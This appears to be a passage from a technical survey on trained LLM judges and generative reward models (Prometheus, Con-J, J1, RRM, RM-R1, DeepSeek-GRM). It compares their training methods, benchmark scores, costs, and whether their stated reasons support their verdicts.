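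Three such evaluators appeared in October 2023. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model, can critique one response or compare two, and *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes its training data as real user queries from 58 scenarios. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's judgments and reports over 90% agreement with GPT-4, which is higher than the agreement between people. That figure measures how well the models imitate GPT-4, and a judge with perfect agreement would repeat all of GPT-4's mistakes. The third evaluator, Prometheus, also takes a scoring rubric and a reference answer as input.

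### What one training record contains

The input in each Prometheus record consists of an instruction, a response, a rubric that describes one criterion and what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The model learns to write feedback on the response, followed by a score.

In one test item built the same way, the instruction is to explain photosynthesis so a middle school student could understand it, and the rubric measures whether a non-expert could follow the answer. The response is accurate but uses chemical formulas and terms such as "biochemical reaction". Prometheus writes feedback citing the unexplained terms and the lack of relatable analogies, then gives a score of 3.

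GPT-4 produced almost all of the training data:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics. GPT-4 read four at a time, made up new ones and paraphrased them, which brought the total to 1,000.
2. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that test the criterion, each with a reference answer.
3. For each instruction and each score from 1 to 5, GPT-4 wrote a response that should earn that score, along with feedback explaining why.

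This gave 100,000 records, with 20,000 for each score. GPT-4 had to write each response with as many sentences as the reference answer, so that length would not reveal the score.

GPT-4 chose the flaws in each response to suit a target score, so its feedback can describe flaws that it put there on purpose. With an ordinary label-conditioned rationale, the responses already exist and the model has to justify a label that may be wrong. GPT-4 may still write a response that doesn't match its target score. When it graded responses of this kind without being told the target, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the targets.

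Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues trained from Llama-2-Chat, reached 0.86 on the same test, even with rubrics it had not seen. On three benchmarks whose responses were not deliberately mediocre, the 13B model's correlation with GPT-4's scores was about 0.47. Prometheus may have learned what GPT-4's deliberately mediocre answers look like, which would help less on these benchmarks. Another possible reason for the drop, suggested by Kim and colleagues, is that the benchmarks' instructions are much shorter than those in the training data.

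### Scoring and comparing in one model

Prometheus could only score single responses. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons by reusing the five responses to each instruction. These made ten pairs per instruction, or 200,000 pairs from 20,000 instructions. In each pair, the response with the higher target score was the winner.

GPT-4 then wrote feedback for each pair after being told which response had won. Its instructions were to leave the winner until the end, write what looked like a reasoning process, and use the reference answer without mentioning it. Prometheus 2 therefore learned from label-conditioned rationales written as if GPT-4 had reached the verdict itself. Five annotators checked 200 of them and found that 99.5% agreed with the verdict and 98.5% suited the criterion. The first figure is unsurprising because GPT-4 knew the verdict, and neither check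 measured whether the statements about the responses were true.

To combine the two skills, Kim and colleagues trained one model to score and another to compare, then merged their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is

θ = αθ_score + (1 − α)θ_compare.

With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.3 in the other becomes 0.25. The final models used a variant that first randomly drops some of the changes made in training and rescales the rest. In the table below, "scoring" is the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and "comparing" is the average agreement with people's choices on three others.

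| Training | Mistral 7B, scoring | Mistral 7B, comparing | Mixtral 8x7B, scoring | Mixtral 8x7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both, in one model | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two models, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

A single model trained on both kinds of data was worse at scoring than one trained on scores alone, while merging separately trained models improved both skills. Merging two models trained on the same format didn't help, so the benefit comes from combining the formats, though Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain the benefit. The 7B scoring average of 0.624 may be slightly too high, because the paper gives two values for one of its three benchmarks, and using the lower one gives 0.610.

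Merging also made the verdicts from comparing responses more consistent with those from scoring them separately. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 human-labelled pairs, Auto-J picked the preferred response 76% of the time when comparing, but gave it the higher score only 47% of the time when scoring each response separately. For the larger Prometheus 2, the figures were 86% when comparing and 81% when scoring.

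### Agreement with people

The first Prometheus paper reports a correlation of 0.897 between the model's scores and human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. With only 45 responses, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus is roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the gap between the two models means little. Kim and colleagues left out mathematics and code, where they expected GPT-4 to be stronger. GPT-4 wrote some of the responses to match target scores from 1 to 5, and a wide spread in quality makes a high correlation easier to get.

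The figure was much lower on FLASK, a larger test with human scores for 2,000 responses on 12 broad criteria, such as factuality and logical correctness. The table shows each model's correlation with those scores.

| Evaluator | Correlation with people on FLASK |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, no evaluator training | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.545 |
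| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 |

Kim and colleagues say that Prometheus 2 halves the gap between GPT-4 and the best earlier open evaluator, but they use Prometheus's score of 0.449 as the baseline. With Auto-J as the baseline, the gap shrinks by 40%.

People comparing feedback from Prometheus and GPT-4 preferred Prometheus's about 59% of the time. They mostly rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical. But people can prefer feedback that is wrong. One question describes a man facing a pole just after sunrise, with the pole's shadow falling to his right, and asks which way he is facing. The answer is south, and the response being graded says east. GPT-4's feedback correctly says south and Prometheus's says west, yet the annotators marked GPT-4's down for being abstract.

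### From imitating judgments to preferring correct ones

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that an evaluator trained only to imitate good judgments learns phrases that also appear in bad ones. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be right for one pair and wrong for another, where the correct judgment is the same sentence with the numbers swapped.

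Suppose a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair are each 30 words long and differ in only two words. If training raises the log-probability of each of the 28 shared words by 0.1, the imitation loss falls by 2.8, although the model is no better at picking the preferred response. DPO compares the two judgments, so the same change adds 2.8 to both log-probabilities and cancels out. The DPO loss falls only if the model learns which judgment fits the responses.

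Con-J, a judge model, starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and needs human preference labels but no teacher model. It judges each pair of responses eight times, and the researchers match judgments that reach the right verdict with ones that don't. Because all eight sometimes agree, which leaves nothing to contrast, the researchers also tell the model that one response is better, then that the other is, and pair the two resulting arguments. Like other outcome-based filters, this method checks only whether the verdict is correct.

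The table shows accuracy on the researchers' own human-labelled test data.

| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, no further training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar model, same starting model and data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
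| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Imitation added one or two points, while learning from contrasting judgments added between 8 and 22. The small gain from imitation probably understates what it can do in general, because the model was imitating its own text and so had little to learn. Self-Taught Evaluators improved a lot by imitating filtered judgments. But Atla's *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* reports that imitation alone made the company's judge overfit and perform worse than the model it started from. Atla sells evaluators, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

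Con-J beat the scalar model clearly only in creative writing. In mathematics and code the differences were under one point and not statistically significant.

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea on a larger scale, with 680,000 examples and models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it combined DPO with an imitation loss and used three kinds of preference pair. The first contrasts two full critiques that each include a verdict, and the second contrasts two verdicts without explanations. The third is "response deduction", where the model works backwards from a judgment to the response. Training on bare verdicts focuses the model on choosing the winner, a focus that NVIDIA's long justifications may have diluted. The 8B model outperformed GPT-4o on pairwise benchmarks, and the models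 had the best results on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

### Removing the feedback, the rubric or the reference answer

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B Prometheus several times, leaving out one component each time. The table shows how the models' scores correlate with GPT-4's target scores on the researchers' own test set, and with the scores GPT-4 gave on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 short chat prompts.

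| Version | Own test, familiar rubrics | Own test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, no evaluator training | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.175 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| – without rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| – without feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| – without reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation the most on every test set. Kim and colleagues think this is because an evaluator with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Removing the rubric had little effect when the rubrics were familiar, but lowered the correlation by about 0.1 on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench.

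Writing feedback helped a lot on the researchers' own test, where GPT-4 had inserted the flaws and explained them. On Vicuna Bench it raised agreement by only 0.044, which is about the size of the sampling error with 320 responses. All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't show how the feedback affects agreement with people.

Prometheus 2 tests how removing the reference answer affects an evaluator's correlation with human scores. On FLASK, the correlation fell from 0.555 to 0.411 for the 8x7B model, but only from 0.386 to 0.377 for Mixtral without evaluator training. Evaluator training therefore raised the correlation by 0.17 with a reference answer and by 0.03 without one. On BiGGen Bench, the gains were 0.15 and 0.10. This matters for reward models because a policy in training answers many open-ended prompts that have no reference answer.

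Other tests of written reasons also give mixed results. Ye and colleagues at Tsinghua found that a Con-J trained and tested without rationales was about as accurate as the version with them on ordinary test data, but less robust when they had planted a bias in the training data. In *Think-J* (2025), asking an untrained model to reason before its verdict lowered its RewardBench score from 68.8 to 58.8, and left another model's score almost unchanged at 77.5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy. Removing the explanation generally made verdicts less consistent on easy cases. On hard cases, weaker models became less consistent, while some of the strongest became slightly more consistent.

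These results fit NVIDIA's experiment with label-only training. There is less reason to expect a large gain from feedback than from the reference answer and the rubric, because they provide information the evaluator may lack, while feedback can only help it use information it already has.

### Dependence on the teacher's tastes

GPT-4 wrote 950 of Prometheus's 1,000 rubrics and determined what counted as a perfect or mediocre answer, so a model trained on this data could learn preferences that people don't share. On 2,000 test pairs built from GPT-4's target scores, the 7B Prometheus 2 chose the intended winner 93% of the time, more often than GPT-4 (86%). On the three human-labelled benchmarks, it matched people's choices only 71% to 75% of the time. Part of this difference is noise in people's choices, since GPT-4 reached 80% to 91% on the same benchmarks.

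These preferences may not be specific to GPT-4. On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 model's scores correlated at 0.66 with GPT-4's, 0.63 with Claude 3 Opus's and 0.56 with people's. Claude wasn't used in its training, so the model seems to have learned something that strong language models have in common. That could be a shared bias, or their scores could just be less noisy than human ones.

A user could try to address this problem by writing a rubric with different standards. The ablation shows that Prometheus uses its rubric, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether a rubric can override what the model learned from GPT-4. They could have scored the same responses under a rubric that rewards detail and one that rewards brevity, then checked whether the ranking reversed.

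Another approach is to train the judge without a teacher model. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes its method as the first attempt to train a judge without scores from GPT-4. Con-J learns its verdicts from human labels and its reasons from its own samples. It beat GPT-4o by 17 points on creative writing, which a judge trained to imitate GPT-4o would be unlikely to do. Con-J depends on the annotators' tastes instead of a teacher's, but a developer can at least choose the annotators and write their guidelines.

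Preference training doesn't automatically remove the dependence. In *FairJudge* (2026), the preferred judgment in each pair comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one, so the model learns to prefer the teacher's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### Comparison with later judges

The table gives overall RewardBench scores. The first four rows come from Ye and colleagues' tests, and the others from *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), which introduces RISE-Judge.

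| Judge | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 2023 | 62.3 |
| Prometheus 2 | 2024 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no judge training | 2024 | 84.1 |
| Con-J 7B | 2024 | 86.5 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 2025 | 88.2 |
| SFR-Judge 70B (Wang and colleagues at Salesforce) | 2024 | 92.7 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 2025 | 92.7 |

By late 2024, a general-purpose open model with no judge training scored 12 points higher than Prometheus 2. The judges trained on contrasting judgments did much better than the two that only imitated GPT-4, but they also started from newer models. RISE-Judge 32B, which was trained first to imitate judgments and then with DPO, matched SFR-Judge using 40,000 training examples to SFR-Judge's 680,000. Its stronger starting model may explain much of that difference.

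NVIDIA's scalar model from 2024 scored 93.7, slightly above the best of these scores. The original comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-4o are out of date, because much stronger general models have replaced both. Matching GPT-4 in 2023 is not evidence that an evaluator could judge the output of a 2026 model, especially in mathematics and code, which the most favourable human test left out.

Small evaluators of this kind can still be useful where cost or consistency matters. M-Prometheus-3B, a later model in the Prometheus line, scored 0.245 on a measure of inconsistent verdicts on easy cases, compared with 0.530 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and developers have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning to improve accuracy.

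## Judges trained by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

Outcome-only training doesn't require anyone to supply rationales. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, a program compares each verdict with the label, and each update makes the assessments with matching verdicts more likely.

### What the reward can distinguish

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Response B introduces the disease and explains seven of them, and the label marks B as better.

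Suppose a judge writes eight assessments of this pair and five correctly choose B. If the reward is +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97. The table shows the GRPO advantages of four possible assessments.

| Content of the assessment | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of every symptom for accuracy | B | +1 | +0.77 |
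| A remark that B is longer | B | +1 | +0.77 |
| The same check, then a preference for the shorter list | A | −1 | −1.29 |
| A remark that A looks tidier | A | −1 | −1.29 |

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an assessment, so it reinforces a remark about length as strongly as a check for accuracy. Careful assessments receive more reward only if they pick the winner more often across many pairs.

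In the published example, the trained judge picks B partly because A lists vision loss, which the judge calls untypical of sickle-cell disease, although the disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a recognised complication. Chen and colleagues present this assessment as good, but it includes a doubtful medical claim that the reward can't penalise.

If a share p of the assessments match the label, each of those has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). When all the verdicts agree, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. When only one of 16 matches the label, its advantage is +3.87. This helps a judge learn from a rare correct assessment, but it also makes labelling errors more harmful. If 15 assessments correctly prefer A and the label is wrongly B, the one assessment that prefers B gets the +3.87 advantage.

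Using 0 instead of −1 for wrong verdicts gives the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both schemes on an 8B judge. The judge trained with −1 scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench and 6.3 points lower on a test of 205 pairs with detailed instructions. If every assessment had a readable verdict, these differences are chance variation between training runs, so other small gaps between judges may be chance too.

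### Four judges from 2025

Four projects published judges of this kind within about two months. DeepSeek-GRM, whose gains from repeated sampling were discussed earlier, comes from Liu and colleagues. RM-R1 comes from Chen and colleagues, and J1 from Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the fourth, RRM. The table gives RewardBench scores for a single judgment per pair.

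| Judge | Starting model | Pairs used in reinforcement learning | What it writes before the verdict | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | 237,000 | Its own principles, then critiques and scores from 1 to 10 | 86.0 |
| RRM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | About 420,000 | Free reasoning | 91.2 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Under 100,000 | A weighted rubric, or its own solution to the problem | 91.4 |
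| J1 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 22,000 | Free reasoning of about 500 tokens | 93.3 |

The training data varies a lot. J1 uses only synthetic pairs. In 17,000 of them, the losing response answers an altered instruction, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, and in the other 5,000 it is a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. RRM combines existing preference data, pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and 180,000 pairs in which a program checked which answer was correct. RM-R1 mostly uses Skywork, a public preference dataset, plus pairs about code and mathematics.

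RRM and J1 start directly with reinforcement learning, although RRM's starting model had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. RM-R1 is first trained to imitate about 8,700 assessments from stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were told which response was preferred. DeepSeek-GRM is first trained to imitate its own filtered judgments, some of which it wrote with the winner given as a hint. Liu and colleagues noticed that there were sometimes shortcuts in the hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

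Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| No further training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 89.5 |
| – with self-written rubrics | 90.1 |
| – with rubrics and a choice between chat and reasoning tasks | 90.8 |
| – with all of these, after imitating stronger models | 91.4 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points. Each later step adds 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is close to the benchmark's sampling error. Imitating stronger models may still make training more stable. A 14B version trained without the imitation step wrote longer and longer assessments, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

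In DeepSeek-GRM, reinforcement learning after the imitation stage raised the average over several benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. In a model trained without the filtered judgments, it raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7. Removing the self-written principles lowered the final score to 67.5. Principles helped less without training. GPT-4o scored about the same with its own principles as with none. Its scores rose by about 1.5 points when Liu and colleagues kept only principles that had led to the right verdict, but this filter used the test answers.

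J1 can be compared with EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. At 70B, EvalPlanner scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.8 against 93.3), while J1 was ahead on JudgeBench (60.0 against 56.6). At 8B, J1 led by 2.7 points on RewardBench and almost 12 on JudgeBench. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help a weaker starting model more. However, Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select their J1 models, so their RewardBench scores are probably a little high.

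### Writing reasons compared with training on labels alone

In most published comparisons, the judges and scalar models differ in both training data and starting model. Liu and colleagues made a better comparison by training a scalar model from Gemma-2-27B on all the compatible data from DeepSeek-GRM. They tested on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and RMB. One part of PPE uses human votes on chatbot responses, and the other uses pairs in which only one answer is correct. RMB measures helpfulness and harmlessness in practical situations.

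| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 |

The judge scores clearly higher than the scalar model on RewardBench and RMB but lower on both parts of PPE, even with 32 judgments. The lower score on the correctness part is surprising, since reasoning should help most there. More than half of that gap comes from one programming test, where the scalar model scored 68.8 and the judge 50.1, about the same as guessing. Code may be hard to judge through written reasoning without running it. J1's 70B judge scored 66.0 on this test, also below the 27B scalar model, although it did much better in mathematics (86.0 against 73.2).

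On human preferences, the scalar model also beat J1's 70B judge (66.3) and narrowly beat DeepSeek-R1, a 671B reasoning model (68.0). J1's training improved agreement with human preferences by 0.4 points, compared with 7.2 points on correct answers. Its synthetic pairs train it to detect wrong answers and ignored instructions, but contain little information about which of two acceptable responses people prefer.

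#### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*Generative Reward Models* (October 2024) tests how well each method generalizes to new data. It predates the four judges above and, like Con-J, uses DPO to contrast right and wrong judgments. All the models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judges' scores are majority votes over 32 samples.

After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar model, the judge that reasons first, and a judge that outputs only the verdict all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, which none of them had trained on, the reasoning judge scored 81.9 and the verdict-only judge scored 78.9. But voting had added 3.8 points to the reasoning judge's score, so its lead would apparently disappear with a single judgment.

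The difference was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset about mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the reasoning judge scored 90.2%, while the scalar and verdict-only models scored about 94%. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the reasoning judge scored 87.2, the verdict-only judge 70.8, and the scalar model less than random guessing. Voting can't explain the 16-point gap between the two judges. The models without written reasoning had probably learned features that identify the winner only in UltraInteract. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a scalar model struggles to learn whether a mathematical answer is correct and may rely on how detailed the solution is.

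The source of the rationales also affects how well a judge generalizes. Judges that imitated label-conditioned rationales did as well as the DPO judge on held-out pairs, but did worse than the original Llama model on RewardBench. The paper's explanation is that the judge imitates rationales it would not have written itself, and then writes different ones on unfamiliar tasks. RM-R1 also starts from label-conditioned rationales, but it then learns from its own assessments, which may correct the problem.

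#### The same data without the reasoning

As a control, the RRM team trained DirectJudge on the same data and from the same starting models, but had it give the verdict immediately. DirectJudge writes its verdict as a one-line answer rather than outputting a scalar score.

| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
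| RRM 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

The gain comes almost entirely from the Reasoning category. Reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy by 4 points on Chat-Hard at 32B and by almost 5 points on Safety at 7B. The comparison may also overstate RRM's advantage, because both judges start from models already trained to reason at length before answering, and DirectJudge had to unlearn this.

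*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the opposite pattern in Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, where turning on reasoning helped most on Chat-Hard. Those were general models prompted to judge, whereas DirectJudge was trained on hundreds of thousands of labels. A model may learn from labels to notice the subtle faults in Chat-Hard without writing out its reasoning, but it can't so easily learn from them to solve a new mathematics problem in one step.

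Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with a 32B model trained on the same pairs to output only the answer. The two were nearly equal on RewardBench (91.4 and 90.9), but RM-R1 led by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RM-R1 had imitated assessments from stronger models, which could explain some of this lead. Among smaller models, the 8B Skywork scalar model averaged 77.5 on these three benchmarks, higher than the 7B versions of RM-R1, which averaged 73.9 and 69.2. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that JudgeLRM-7B, another small reasoning judge, did worse than even the weaker scalar models.

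Reasoning can also fail to help judges of images and text. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that it helped more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and gave larger models little benefit. Some judges trained with reinforcement learning did not get better at judging reasoning, and became worse at recognising when a response was good on one criterion but bad on another.

These comparisons support writing a rationale before the verdict when the judge can work out an answer itself, and when the pairs differ from its training data. They give little reason to do so for predicting ordinary human preferences on familiar prompts, especially with a small judge.

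### Voting and longer reasoning

The table shows what voting over several judgments added. DeepSeek-GRM, which scores each response, adds up the scores instead of counting verdicts.

| Judge | Benchmark | One judgment | Vote | Judgments in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM 7B | RewardBench | 82.2 | 84.8 | 16 |
| RRM 32B | RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.9 | 16 |
| J1 8B | PPE | 59.8 | 61.3 | 32 |
| J1 70B | PPE | 69.6 | 70.4 | 32 |
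| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Average of several | 69.9 | 71.0 | 32 |

In both families with two sizes, the smaller judge gains more. DeepSeek-GRM's gain is smaller here than the one described earlier, which Liu and colleagues measured relative to a single randomly sampled judgment. If the judge instead picks the most likely token at each step, one judgment already scores 69.9. This is the fairer baseline, since a developer who runs only one judgment would generate it this way.

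Liu and colleagues improved voting by training a second model to predict which assessments lead to the right verdict and counting only the half it rated highest. This raised the score with 32 judgments to 72.8. Some of that gain comes from what the second model learned from the labels rather than from the additional reasoning.

Voting does little to remove a bias that affects most of a judge's samples, such as position bias. J1's 8B judge changed its verdict on 37% of PPE pairs with one correct answer when the responses were swapped. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 29%. A version that scored each response separately, and so couldn't have a position bias, gave tied scores on 9% of pairs. It was right regardless of order on 54%, compared with 44% for the best pairwise version.

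Longer reasoning also tends to raise accuracy. The RRM team limited how many tokens its judges could write, and higher limits gave better results at 7B, 14B and 32B. Part of the gain may be because low limits cut judges off in the middle of an argument. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate 14B judge for each limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy still rose with the limit. But Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on a sample of 300 RewardBench pairs than a 236B judge that wrote much shorter assessments.

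### What the reasoning costs

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 400. A scalar model reads 1,000 tokens to score both responses, because it reads the prompt twice. A judge of the same size reads 900 and might write 500, as J1 does, so it processes about 1.4 times as many tokens, and writing a token takes longer than reading one. Writing 32 judgments raises the total to about 17 times that of the scalar model, even if the judge reads the pair only once.

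Comparisons also add compute when a policy writes more than two responses per prompt. In the RRM experiments, the policy being trained wrote eight responses per prompt, and RRM compared each with four random opponents. That takes 32 judgments per prompt and about 11 times as many tokens as scoring the eight responses with a scalar model, under the same assumptions. The real ratio could be much higher, because RRM can write up to 8,192 tokens per judgment.

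To find only the best of eight responses, a knockout tournament needs seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. On a set of mathematics problems, the 32B RRM's choices were correct 90.0% of the time with a tournament and 90.3% with ratings from pairwise comparisons. Using eight votes per comparison raised the tournament's result to only 90.4%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%.

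Several methods use long reasoning only on difficult pairs. *CAMEL* (2026) has the judge reconsider its verdict when its confidence is low. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) samples five short answers in parallel and starts a longer assessment if too few of them agree. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a quick scalar score and a slower written judgment in one model. These methods should save most of the computation when easy pairs are common, but when the judge is confident in a wrong verdict, they skip the reasoning that might have corrected it.

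Other successors change the training signal. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats the written reasoning as a hidden step in the Bradley-Terry model, so training accounts for the gap between the scores as well as which is higher. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the model that writes the reasoning together with a scalar model that takes it as input. *ConsistRM* (2026) replaces labels with agreement among the judge's own outputs. This removes the need for annotators, but it can also reward a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response.

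### Better verdicts and better policies

A judge's accuracy on benchmarks matters for RLHF only if it leads to a better policy. In the RRM paper, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard before training, 51.9 after DPO on preference labels from GPT-4o, and 55.4 after DPO on labels from the 32B RRM. The confidence intervals for the two trained policies overlap, and no policy was trained on labels from a scalar model or DirectJudge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the written reasoning helped.

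*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training policies with rewards from two kinds of judge, one that learned by imitation to output only the answer and one that learned through GRPO to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, a separate reward model rated the policy trained with the answer-only judge higher.

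At their peaks, the policies trained with answer-only judges led those trained with reasoning judges by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. The one exception was the pairing of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, where the policy trained with the reasoning judge led by 35 points.

The paper does not identify the cause. The judges differ in training method as well as in whether they reason, and the model that rated the policies could have its own biases. A fixed test also uses responses that other models wrote earlier, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones that may exploit the judge's weaknesses. A developer choosing between the two kinds of judge should therefore compare the policies trained with each, because a judge with a higher benchmark score may not produce a better policy.

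## Whether a judge's stated reasons support its verdict

Developers can check a judge's verdict against a label. Checking its reasons means asking separately whether they match the reasons people give, whether they are true and sufficient to justify the verdict, and whether they caused it. On the oxygen pair, a judge that mentions the false claim about respiration gives the same reason as the annotator, but it may still have chosen Response 1 because of its length.

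### Matching human reasons one by one

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba use "rationale consistency" to mean how well a judge's reasons match human reasons, and measure it with a procedure called MetaJudge. For each pair of responses in HelpSteer3, GPT-5 turns the annotators' comments into a checklist of separate, specific criticisms, leaving out vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the annotators contradict each other. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 (the judge missed it, contradicted it or mentioned it only vaguely) to 1 (the judge made the same point in full).

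Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a broad remark such as "Response 2 is inaccurate" can't earn credit several times. If s(i, j) is the score of human point i against the judge's reason j, and the checklist has n points, the consistency for one pair is

(1/n) · max Σ s(i, j),

where the sum covers the matched points and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. If the best matches for a four-point checklist score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the consistency is 0.5. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

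In one example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, about playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred Response B. Their checklist has four points: Response A omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while Response B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose B. o3 gives three of the four points, missing only the hashtags, so it scores 75%. o3-mini scores 0% because it instead cites B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which says the ads are under 100 characters, none of which is on the checklist.

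o3-mini's reasons are weak, because a heading doesn't show that the ads are short enough. But the checklist is debatable too. Response A's first ad has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, and "count limit 100" could also mean 100 words. Someone who read the prompt that way could prefer B for good reasons that the checklist lacks.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 pairs, with 250 each from general conversation, science and technology, code, and multilingual prompts. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar contrast.

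Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, for the matching barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983, with a typical difference of 0.006). However, both models were given the same instructions to be strict and favour low scores, so they could share the same errors. A manual check of 93 checklists found that GPT-5 had represented the annotators' comments faithfully, but it did not cover the matching. Wang and colleagues also collected 207 creative-writing pairs from different annotators, and the ranking of models was similar on those pairs (correlation of 0.85).

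### What a person would score

A consistency of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score, because each checklist pools comments from several annotators and one annotator rarely mentions everything.

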